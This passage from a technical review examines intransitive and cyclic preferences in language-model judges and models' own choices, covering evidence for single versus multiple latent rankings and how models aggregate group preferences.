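The measure of non-transitivity is the share of responses that belong to a group of three or more, excluding groups in which every pair ties. This gives much higher figures than counting non-transitive triples. Suppose a judge ranks seven responses consistently but ties the first with the last. The tie links all seven into one group, so the measure is 100%, although only five of the 35 triples are non-transitive and none is a cycle.

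Yu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Max to judge responses from 14 systems, trained Qwen2.5-7B on its verdicts, and tested the result on seven other systems. The figures for the trained evaluators are averages over five training sets:

| Evaluator | Responses in non-transitive groups | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max, the teacher | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on all verdicts | 64.3% | 66.5% |
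| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on filtered verdicts | 50.5% | 67.1% |

The filter reduced non-transitivity by almost 14 percentage points, and by about 12 when Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B. Removing a random 20% of the verdicts had little effect, so the reduction did not come from using less data. But ELSPR also removes many verdicts that changed with the order of the responses. A control that removed only those verdicts would show whether deleting cycles reduces non-transitivity further.

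The average gain in agreement with people was 0.6 points, which is too small to establish an improvement. The human labels cover about 650 questions, so each agreement rate has a standard error of nearly two points. Gupta and Kumar also found no clear benefit when they reversed the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle. Compared with ranking by win rate, their method put one more pair of systems in the human order for one judge, one fewer for another, and made no difference for the other two.

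Other methods combine verdicts differently instead of deleting them. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes TrustJudge, which aggregates probabilities, and LLM-RankFusion, which merges rankings from several models.

### Error or disagreement

ELSPR treats the verdicts it removes as low-quality data, but conflicting criteria can make even a careful judge's preferences cyclic. Yu and colleagues give an example in the paper's appendix, where a judge prefers whichever of two responses wins on at least two of rigour, richness and vividness.

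With human labels, the filter could erase a real division of opinion. If developers kept only the majority's choice for each pair in the group of 20, each response would have one win. ELSPR would then treat all three as tied and discard every label, including the preference for A over B, which 16 of the 20 people share. The evaluator would look more consistent because it had learned nothing about the disagreement. Yu and colleagues' experiments don't raise this problem directly, since one model supplied all their training verdicts.

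Showing each pair of responses in both orders exposes position bias, and collecting more labels reduces noise. Noise among equally good responses produces cycles in both directions about equally often, so if new annotators from the same population keep producing a cycle in the same direction, noise is an unlikely explanation.

Testing whether a cycle comes from disagreement requires having the same people judge all three pairs. If each person's verdicts are consistent but the majority verdicts form a cycle, the cycle reflects a difference of opinion, and deleting it discards information about the group. If the three majorities in the cycle add up to more than 200%, consistent people can't have produced it, because each of them can agree with at most two of the three verdicts.

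In Feng and colleagues' human study, twenty graduate students judged a sample of the questions, and their verdicts on 33% of the hard pairs were inconsistent between the two orders. The researchers treat this as evidence that human judgement is unreliable, but different students judged the two orders, so the study can't distinguish a student who guessed from two students with firm and opposite opinions.

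Making a judge use the same criteria for every pair tests whether changes of criterion cause its contradictions. When Feng and colleagues had judges write one set of criteria per question and apply it throughout, inconsistency between orders fell by 16% and the number of changes needed for a consistent ranking fell by 11%. Shifting criteria seem to explain some of the contradictions, but not most. A cycle that persists might come from several hidden rankings within one model, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* proposes.

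Developers can measure the cyclic part of their data before deciding whether to delete it. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes the Hodge decomposition, which splits comparisons into a part that fits a ranking, a part made of three-way cycles, and a part made of larger loops that can't be resolved locally. When every pair has been compared, the third part is zero, and the first two match the ranking and cyclic parts of the hybrid reward-cyclic model. The decomposition gives the size of the cyclic part, but finding its cause requires repeated labels and a record of who gave them.

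## Cycles in a model's own choices and the case for several hidden rankings

Researchers can trace a cycle in a group's preferences to its members' rankings if they know who gave each label. They have no such record for a single language model. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, two explanations are common. It may have one ranking and sometimes depart from it by chance, most often when two options are close. Or it may have several consistent rankings and use different ones on different occasions, so that pooling its answers produces a cycle, as pooling an electorate's votes can.

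Averaging more answers will recover a model's ranking if the cycle in its preferences is noise, but will only measure the cycle more precisely if it comes from several rankings.

### One utility scale for 500 events

The best evidence for a single ranking comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 23 language models to choose between possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models had to answer "A" or "B". In most experiments, the researchers asked about each pair ten times in each order, for a total of 20 answers.

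The 500 events make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about each one. The researchers started with a random selection of pairs in which every event appeared equally often, then added pairs whose events had few comparisons so far and seemed close in value.

To turn the answers into utilities, they used a *Thurstonian model*, in which each event *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and its own variance σ²(*x*). The language model behaves as if it drew a utility for each event from a normal distribution and chose the higher one. The chance that it prefers *x* to *y* is then

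$$\Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu(x)-\mu(y), \qquad s^2 = \sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)$$

Here *d* is the gap between the two averages, *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between the two draws, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This chance is above one half exactly when *x* has the higher average utility, so the predicted majority choices always follow a ranking, and real cycles would be evidence against this utility model.

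Mazeika and colleagues sampled triples of events and estimated how often the models' choices formed a cycle. The rate fell sharply as the models' scores on the MMLU exam benchmark rose, and it was below 1% for the largest models, compared with the 25% that tossing a coin for every pair would give. The researchers deliberately added close pairs, where we would expect more cycles, so the low rate is unlikely to be the result of easy questions. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately.

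GPT-4o's utilities also stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, or placed them after long extracts from software projects. Some models always picked the same letter for certain pairs, whichever event it stood for. The researchers treat this as a way of expressing indifference, because averaging the results from both orders of the options gives 50% and makes the utilities fit better. But averaging would also improve the fit if the cause were ordinary position bias.

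A low cycle rate doesn't rule out a model using several rankings, though. Suppose a model used the ranking A, B, C 60% of the time and B, C, A the other 40%. It would choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C every time, and A over C 60% of the time. Its majority choices would never cycle, because it uses one ranking more than half the time.

### Condorcet winners in kidney allocation

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, compared the choices of nine language models with those of people deciding which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In one experiment, the patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were either healthy or had skin cancer in remission. These attributes give eight profiles and 28 pairs. Each model judged all the pairs in 30 separate runs.

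The researchers report a Condorcet winner for each model they list, and it always matches the profile with the highest overall win rate. The winner is the young, healthy patient who rarely drinks. This result is weak evidence against cycles, because that profile is at least as good as every other on all three attributes. A model could have a cycle among the remaining profiles and still choose this patient every time. Only nine of the 28 pairs involve a trade-off between attributes.

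For five of the models, the order by win rate matched the *Kemeny–Young ranking*, which contradicts as few of the pairwise choices as possible. The two orders differed for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. The size of the majorities can make the orders differ even without cycles, so the difference doesn't show that these models had cycles.

Other results from the study fit the single-ranking view better. The two DeepSeek models almost always chose the younger patient, whatever the other attributes. A model that compares age first, and uses other attributes only to break ties, can't produce a cycle.

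The models also rarely changed their answers. In another experiment with 14 pairs of patients, between 0.2% and 6.2% of a model's answers went against its usual choice. Among people, 17.3% of answers went against the majority. A model that used one ranking 70% of the time and another 30% of the time would go against its usual choice in 30% of its answers on every pair where the rankings disagreed. But each run kept the earlier questions and answers in the conversation, which may have made a model more likely to stick with one ranking.

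### A test against one noisy ranking

Aviral Chawla, William Thompson and Jean-Gabriel Young argue for several hidden rankings in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They tested seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, on four tasks of 50 items each. The models compared two items at a time, choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should kill, the US city with more inhabitants, or the isotope with the longer half-life. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on how people think self-driving cars should behave.

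Each model judged all 1,225 pairs in a task, with four versions of the instructions and with the options in both orders. The options had random letters as labels, so that a model biased toward "A" would not favour the same item throughout.

Chawla and colleagues then tested whether the answers could come from a single noisy ranking. They sorted the items by Borda score and measured how far each triple fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, which every Bradley–Terry model satisfies. The average shortfall over all triples *T* is

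$$D = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j,k)\in T}\max\big(\max(p_{ij},p_{jk})-p_{ik},\,0\big)$$

where *p*ᵢⱼ is the share of answers that prefer item *i* to item *j*, and *i*, *j* and *k* are in order of Borda score.

Chance alone produces some shortfall, so they needed a baseline. They assumed that the probability of choosing one item over another depends only on the gap between their Borda scores and never falls as the gap widens. They fitted a curve for this relationship to the data without otherwise specifying its shape, then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it. The observed shortfall was larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task.

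The result held when each combination of instructions and order was tested separately, so mixing prompts can't fully explain it. The typical excess over the baseline ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine.

The control for labels is weaker. In the paper's printed algorithm, the program draws two letters for each pair of items and reuses them in every prompt for that pair. If a model favours some letters over others, its answers for that pair will shift. Keeping the instructions and order fixed won't remove the shift, but drawing new letters for every question would remove it.

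### The athlete, the executive and the old woman

One of the paper's examples is a genuine cycle. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. If the model followed a single ranking, it would have the car hit the athlete and spare the old woman. Instead, it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman.

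Three consistent rankings could produce this pattern. The shares here are invented, but they show how it would work:

| Order of sacrifice | Share of answers | Athlete before executive | Executive before old woman | Old woman before athlete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete, executive, old woman | 20% | yes | yes | no |
| Executive, old woman, athlete | 40% | no | yes | yes |
| Old woman, athlete, executive | 40% | yes | no | yes |
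| Total | | 60% | 60% | 80% |

The model might instead have changed its criterion from pair to pair, for example using age in one comparison and occupation in another. It could then have made all three choices nearly every time, with rates adding up to almost 300%. A mixture of consistent rankings can't exceed 200%, for the same reason that a group of consistent people can't. Checking this total for every cycle in the data would be a simple test of the mixture explanation, but Chawla and colleagues don't report it.

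### Fitting several rankings

To estimate the hidden rankings, they extended the Bradley–Terry model. In their *mixture Bradley–Terry model*, each answer uses ranking *k* with probability π_k. With probability α_k the model then ignores the ranking and chooses at random, which allows for cases where a language model declines to judge and says it is picking arbitrarily. Otherwise, it follows that ranking's scores θ. The overall probability of choosing *i* over *j* is

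$$P(i \succ j)=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

They allowed up to five rankings, with a prior that favours using fewer. Counting every ranking equally would overweight those the model hardly uses, so they report an *effective number* of rankings, the exponential of −Σ π_k log π_k, where π_k is the share of ranking k. Two rankings with equal shares count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4.

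| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |

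(An asterisk marks a fit that converged poorly.)

The effective number for people's answers to the Moral Machine was 2.57. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, tends to favor saving children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals. Another, with 26%, favors saving doctors, executives and people who obey the law. The remaining 15% has no clear interpretation. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembles the largest human component, with a correlation of 0.68. The model has no counterpart to the other two.

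More rankings give a model more freedom to fit its data, so Chawla and colleagues also tested the mixture's predictions. They divided the pairs of items into five groups, fitted the mixture to four, and predicted the answers for the fifth. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with or without random choices. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine.

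For jokes and city populations, the gains were small or absent. By the paper's own estimates, five of the seven models had clearly more than one ranking for jokes, and four did for populations, including OLMo 3 7B with 4.86. These estimates don't support the paper's explanation that the gains were limited because the models had close to one ranking on those tasks. Finding several rankings therefore didn't reliably lead to better predictions.

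### How far the evidence goes

A language model's choices can violate strong stochastic transitivity without containing a cycle or coming from several rankings. Suppose a model's population estimates are fairly precise for cities A and B but very uncertain for C. A Thurstonian model could represent this by giving the three cities average values of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5 for A and B and 3 for C. The language model would then choose A over B 92% of the time, B over C 63%, and A over C 74%. These choices contain no cycle, but they violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the model to choose A over C at least 92% of the time.

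Chawla and colleagues include *Utility Engineering* among the work whose assumptions their test rejects. The test rules out a single ranking with the same amount of noise for every item. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between items, so the violations alone don't contradict their model. Only true cycles would contradict it, and the control results measure violations that can occur without cycles.

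The number of fitted rankings also doesn't match the size of the violations well. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture had only one ranking, yet the test rejected a single noisy ranking every time. Gemma 4 31B had one ranking on the Moral Machine and a typical excess of 3.3 percentage points, while GPT-OSS 20B had almost four rankings and a smaller excess of 2.6 points. Something other than a mixture must be causing at least some of the violations, and uneven noise is an obvious candidate.

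The factual tasks raise a similar doubt. Different values could explain why a model ranks an executive above an old woman on one occasion and below her on another, but they can't explain a disagreement about Denver's population. Denver is the nineteenth-largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B put it third in two of its fitted rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, and forty-first in its most common one. Chawla and colleagues call such persistent errors about particular items *structured confusion*.

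That description is reasonable, but it weakens the case for reading the Moral Machine components as systems of values. A model with a single ranking but a very uncertain place for Denver would behave much like a mixture of rankings, since Denver would move up and down from one answer to the next. The Moral Machine components could likewise reflect uncertainty about how to treat one kind of pedestrian.

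The largest estimates are the least certain. DeepSeek-R1 14B's estimate of 4.89 on the Moral Machine is close to the limit of five, so the method could not have found a much higher number. When the researchers generated artificial data from five known rankings, the method recovered the rankings' scores less accurately than it did with fewer rankings, especially when a ranking had little weight. They say that recovery is reliable with up to four rankings, although their main simulations used one, two, three and five. The reported 95% interval for DeepSeek, from 4.86 to 4.91, is narrow only because it assumes that the form of the mixture is correct.

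Some of the hidden rankings could also come from the prompts. The researchers tested strong stochastic transitivity separately for each version of the instructions, but fitted the mixture to all the answers together. Half the versions gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian judging jokes. If the role changed the model's ranking, the fitted mixture could include the changed ranking as another hidden one, even if the model was perfectly consistent within each version.

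A more basic difficulty is that separate pairwise answers contain limited information about the rankings behind them. If a language model used the ranking A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half, it would choose each option in every pair 50% of the time, as if it were tossing a coin. The mixture model can separate such explanations only through its assumptions about the scores and the noise. Its better predictions show that a single Bradley–Terry scale is often too simple, but they don't show that the fitted rankings exist inside the language model. A stricter comparison would predict the same held-out pairs with a general preference model, or with a Thurstonian model that allows uneven noise.

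Several hidden rankings could plausibly explain some cycles, including GPT-OSS 20B's, but this evidence doesn't establish that they do. The low cycle rates that Mazeika and colleagues found don't settle whether a model has several rankings either, since a model with one dominant ranking would also produce few cycles.

### Different answers for different users

If a model does have several rankings, two users could ask it the same question and get opposite answers, each part of a consistent view. One might read that the car should spare the executive and the other that it should spare the athlete, and neither would see a contradiction. Someone who averaged thousands of answers might report a mild preference for sparing the executive, although no user received a mild answer.

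Averages can also hide similarities and differences between models. Chawla and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B had dissimilar overall rankings on the Moral Machine, although some of the fitted rankings behind them agreed. Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B had similar overall rankings, but some of their fitted rankings conflicted.

Whether a single user gets consistent answers depends on how long the model keeps using the same ranking. The mixture model assumes a fresh draw for every question. With the invented shares for GPT-OSS 20B, a user who asked about all three pairs would then get circular answers 32% of the time. If the model drew one ranking at the start of a conversation and kept it, the user would never get circular answers. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, because it treats each comparison as a separate question.

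In the kidney study, the conversation seemed to affect which ranking a model used. When GPT-4o could see its earlier questions and answers, it tended to put light drinking ahead of youth. When Dickerson and colleagues asked each question without that history, it put youth first regardless of drinking, and Claude 3.5 Haiku changed in the same way. A model could therefore give one recommendation to someone who asked about a single pair of patients and a different one to someone who had already worked through a list of pairs. Because the change follows the context, random switching between rankings wouldn't explain it.

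A more direct test would be to ask a model to rank all the options in one response and repeat the request in many new conversations. If the model uses a few distinct rankings, its responses should fall into a few groups, and those groups should predict its pairwise choices. If it has one ranking with noise, its responses should scatter around a single order, with the items it is least certain about moving the furthest.

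## Models asked to decide for a group

Friends who can't agree on a restaurant can type everyone's preferences into a chatbot and ask it to choose. The model then has to turn the preferences stated in the prompt into one decision. This task differs both from the voting rules hidden in training, such as the Copeland rule that Xiao and colleagues find in reward training on majority labels, and from contradictions in a model's own choices, which *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* attributes to several hidden orderings. Even a model whose own preferences are perfectly consistent would need some way to handle a group whose majorities form a cycle.

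### Two people, two rules

In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) showed three models how two people had rated five options and asked for a joint recommendation. The *additive rule* chooses the option with the highest total rating. The *least-misery rule* takes the lower of the two ratings for each option and chooses the option where that rating is highest. The rules disagree in this example from the paper:

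| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's rating | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Other person's rating | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | **10** | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | **4** | 2 |

Du ran two experiments, each with 600 such conflicts and 400 control cases where the rules agree. The first used random ratings from 0 to 10. The second used real ratings from MovieLens, a film database, for pairs of people who had rated at least five of the same films. In one condition the user said nothing about how to combine the ratings, and in another the user told the model to pick a reasonable method and explain it briefly. These are the shares of recommendations in the conflict cases that matched the additive rule:

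| Model | Random ratings: no rule given | Random ratings: choice delegated | Film ratings: no rule given | Film ratings: choice delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

Nearly all the other recommendations matched the least-misery rule. When Du told the models which rule to use on 250 of the random-rating conflicts, they chose the right option in all 1,500 trials, so poor arithmetic can't explain the differences in the table. All three models should give the same answer if the user names a rule, but GPT and Claude could easily give different answers if the user doesn't.

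The percentages don't show whether each model is consistent with itself. Suppose a model always chose the option with the highest product of the two ratings. In the example it would choose D because 4 × 4 is more than 1 × 9, and D is also the least-misery choice. But if one option had ratings of 10 and 4 and another had 5 and 5, it would choose the first, which is also the additive choice. A model could always follow this product rule and still match the additive rule only some of the time.

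Repeating the same prompt is a better test. Du did this for 250 conflicts with no rule given, and GPT changed its choice in 8.0% of cases, Claude in 20.4% and Qwen in 10.0%. If Claude had chosen at random, with a 43.9% chance of picking the additive option each time, about 49% of its choices would have changed. For Qwen the figure would have been about 48%. Both models' choices therefore seem to depend mostly on the ratings, even though neither model consistently follows either of Du's two rules. For GPT, choosing at random with a 95.5% chance of the additive option would have changed about 8.6% of choices, close to the actual rate, so its departures from the additive rule could be chance. Describing the options as restaurants or trips changed GPT's choice in about 15% of cases, nearly twice as often as repeating the prompt.

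Delegating the choice moved Claude and Qwen towards the additive rule in both experiments and moved GPT away from it in the first. Du accepts that asking for an explanation could have contributed to these shifts, since only the delegated prompt included that request.

In a third condition, the user kept control over how to combine the ratings and told the model to check with them when different approaches would lead to different choices. The models made a recommendation in only one of 3,600 responses to conflicts. In almost all the others, they explained which option each approach would lead to and asked the user to decide. Without that instruction, they recommended an option 93% to 98% of the time. So the models can identify when the ratings alone don't determine the choice, at least after a prompt raises the possibility, but they usually choose without asking unless told to ask.

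### Why these conflicts are not cycles

With two people, one option beats another by majority only if at least one person prefers it and neither prefers the other. If A beats B and B beats C, neither person can prefer C to A, so a cycle is impossible.

The two options in each of Du's conflicts tie in a majority vote. One person must rate D above C, because otherwise the lower of D's two ratings couldn't be higher than the lower of C's, and D couldn't be the only least-misery winner. The other person must prefer C for it to have the higher total. The audit therefore tests how models handle disagreements that a majority vote can't settle, where the outcome depends on how strongly people care.

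Both rules give every option a number, so they can't represent a cycle in a larger group either. With evenly spaced values, the additive rule would choose A for the group of 20, as Borda does. The least-misery rule would leave all three answers tied, because each is somebody's last choice.

### Larger groups

The perfect score when Du named the rule came from problems with only ten ratings. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, gave four small models groups of up to eight people and 50 options, and told them which of four rules to apply. The best model, Phi-4, was almost always right with up to 80 ratings. With 50 options, its accuracy depended on both the number of ratings and how the prompt arranged them:

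| Number of ratings | Listed by option | Listed by person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 59% |
| 200 | 53% | 24% |
| 400 | 40% | 16% |

Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised Phi-4's overall accuracy on these groups from 57% to 85%. The models are much weaker than those in Du's audit, so where they fail is poor evidence of where current models would. Layout may still matter for voting, because ballots normally list preferences by person. Majority comparisons also take more work than adding up ratings, since 50 options make 1,225 pairs to compare.

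*Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (2025), by the same researchers, examined what models recommend when they aren't given a rule. Recommendations from three of the four models most resembled those of the additive rule. Gemma 3's were closer to those of a rule that chooses the option with the highest rating from any one person. As in Du's audit, the resemblance doesn't show that a model was applying the rule.

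Some systems never ask the model for a collective choice. In *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions*, Herrera-Poyatos, Zuheros and colleagues (2026) had models score written restaurant reviews and then averaged the scores, so the output cannot contain a cycle. The four London restaurants were so close that neither the model scores nor the reviewers' own star ratings identified a single best one. The researchers recommend reporting the ranking together with every option that could be best. A similar answer would suit cyclic preferences. A model could name the whole Smith set, though the reason would be the cycle rather than statistical uncertainty.

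### Computing a majority outcome

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark that does involve majority comparisons. It reports the benchmark's design and some simple baselines but no results from language models, so it doesn't yet show whether models can work out who wins.

Each of its 600 elections has five voters and three to five candidates. The model plays one voter. It is given its assigned ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and an order for breaking ties, and then submits a ballot. A program checks every ballot the model could submit to see whether any would elect a candidate that its assigned ranking places above the winner under an honest vote. One of the five voting rules is Copeland, which counts majority wins.

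A dishonest vote under Copeland can succeed by creating a cycle. Suppose two voters rank the candidates A, B, C, two rank them C, A, B, and the model's assigned ranking is B, A, C. If the model votes honestly, A beats B four to one and C three to two, so A wins. If it submits B, C, A instead, C beats A three to two, and every candidate has one win. B then wins if it comes first in the tie-breaking order, although four of the five voters prefer A to B.

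The benchmark has 60 Copeland elections where the model can gain by voting falsely. Every such false vote involves a cycle, either before or after the model changes its ballot. Without a cycle, there would be a Condorcet winner both before and after the change, and the new winner would have to beat the old one head to head. The model's honest ballot already ranks the new winner above the old one, so changing it can't add to the new winner's support in that matchup.

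A score on those elections well above the 21.7% a random ballot achieves would be some evidence that models can predict outcomes when cycles occur. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the model might compute the outcome correctly but choose to vote honestly, and the planned limit of 256 tokens per response leaves little room to work out the answer. Asking the model to name the winner from a full set of ballots would be a more direct test.

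A model's knowledge of voting rules is easier to check. *Social Choice Quiz Results* is an online comparison of models' answers about the properties of voting rules. On one question, 8 of 11 answer sheets were entirely correct, including those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The question doesn't test whether a model would apply a suitable rule to a set of ballots.

### Predicting what a population prefers

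A model can also estimate a group's preferences from a sample of its members. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used data from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. In the experiment, 267 people made 8,719 choices between pairs of policy proposals. The 67 proposals came from the two main candidates' programmes. The work first appeared in 2024, and its models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-2, are now several generations old.

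He fine-tuned each model on the choices of a random sample of participants, along with details such as their age, education and political views. The model then predicted the choices of another fifth of the remaining participants from the same kinds of details. To see whether the predictions helped, he calculated each proposal's win rate and measured the squared correlation (R²) between these win rates and those for all 267 people.

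With a 5% sample, adding the predictions raised R² from about 30% to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain was 7 to 10 percentage points. The small sample had a lot of room for improvement because its 13 people supply only about 13 comparisons per proposal, so a random error of around 14 points in each win rate would be normal. The model also received information about people outside the sample.

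A model can predict win rates well without capturing a cycle, because a win rate averages over a proposal's rivals. The Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the group of 20 match every win rate exactly, so their R² would be 100%, but they contain no cycle and predict the wrong majority winner in two of the three pairs.

The fine-tuned models read both proposals before choosing, so their design allows them to represent a cycle. Testing whether they do would require comparing their predictions with real majorities for all three pairs in a cycle. The Brazilian data contain too few choices for this, with an average of about four for each of the 2,211 possible pairs. Order effects would also complicate the test, since some of the fine-tuned models gave the same answer in both orders less than 70% of the time.

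### Would a model notice a cycle?

Literature searches found no published results from a test that gives a model a cyclic set of ballots and checks whether it identifies the cycle, names a tie-breaking rule, or changes its answer when the options are reordered. Such a test may still exist.

The closest evidence comes from other problems where the requested solution may not exist. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open model OSS-120B on tasks such as matching two groups of people. A matching is stable if no two people would rather be with each other than with their assigned partners. When people are indifferent between some partners, stricter versions of this condition can be impossible to meet.

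GPT-5.2 was good at recognizing impossible cases with 10 participants, but with 30 it did no better than the other models. Telling the models that they could answer "no solution" helped them detect impossible cases but also led them to reject solvable ones. When they had to choose from a list of candidate solutions, they chose "none of the above" too rarely. Nearly all their wrong choices met a weaker version of the condition. If a group's preferences form a cycle, a model asked which option beats all the others might make a similar mistake and name the one with the highest average support.

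With three options, counting the votes is probably not the main obstacle. Hosseini and colleagues found that letting models write code removed the errors caused by long preference lists when a question had a definite answer, but didn't help when the preferences left the answer open. For example, when models compared two bundles of items, they tended to assume that the bundle with the better top item was preferable, and their programs contained the same assumption. Similarly, a model could add up Borda points correctly for the group of 20 and recommend A without mentioning that 11 people prefer C.

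That group would make a reasonable test because common voting rules disagree about it. A wins under Borda and under a vote that counts only first choices. Instant-runoff voting eliminates B, whose four supporters then move to C, so C wins by 11 to 9. Because either answer is defensible, the test would have to record the model's choice and also score whether it identifies the cycle and the rule it used.

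The order of the options could determine which one a model chooses. Suppose the model compared two options, kept the majority's choice and compared it with the third. If it started with A and B, A would win and then lose to C. Starting with B and C would lead to A, and starting with C and A would lead to B, so the option considered last would always win. A tester could show the same ballots with the options in different orders, and repeat each prompt to separate the effect of order from the ordinary variation that Du measured.

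The test would also need a control without a cycle. A would beat C by 11 to 9 and become the Condorcet winner if two of the seven people with the ranking C, A, B switched to A, C, B. A model that understood the ballots should report a cycle in the original group and none in the altered one.
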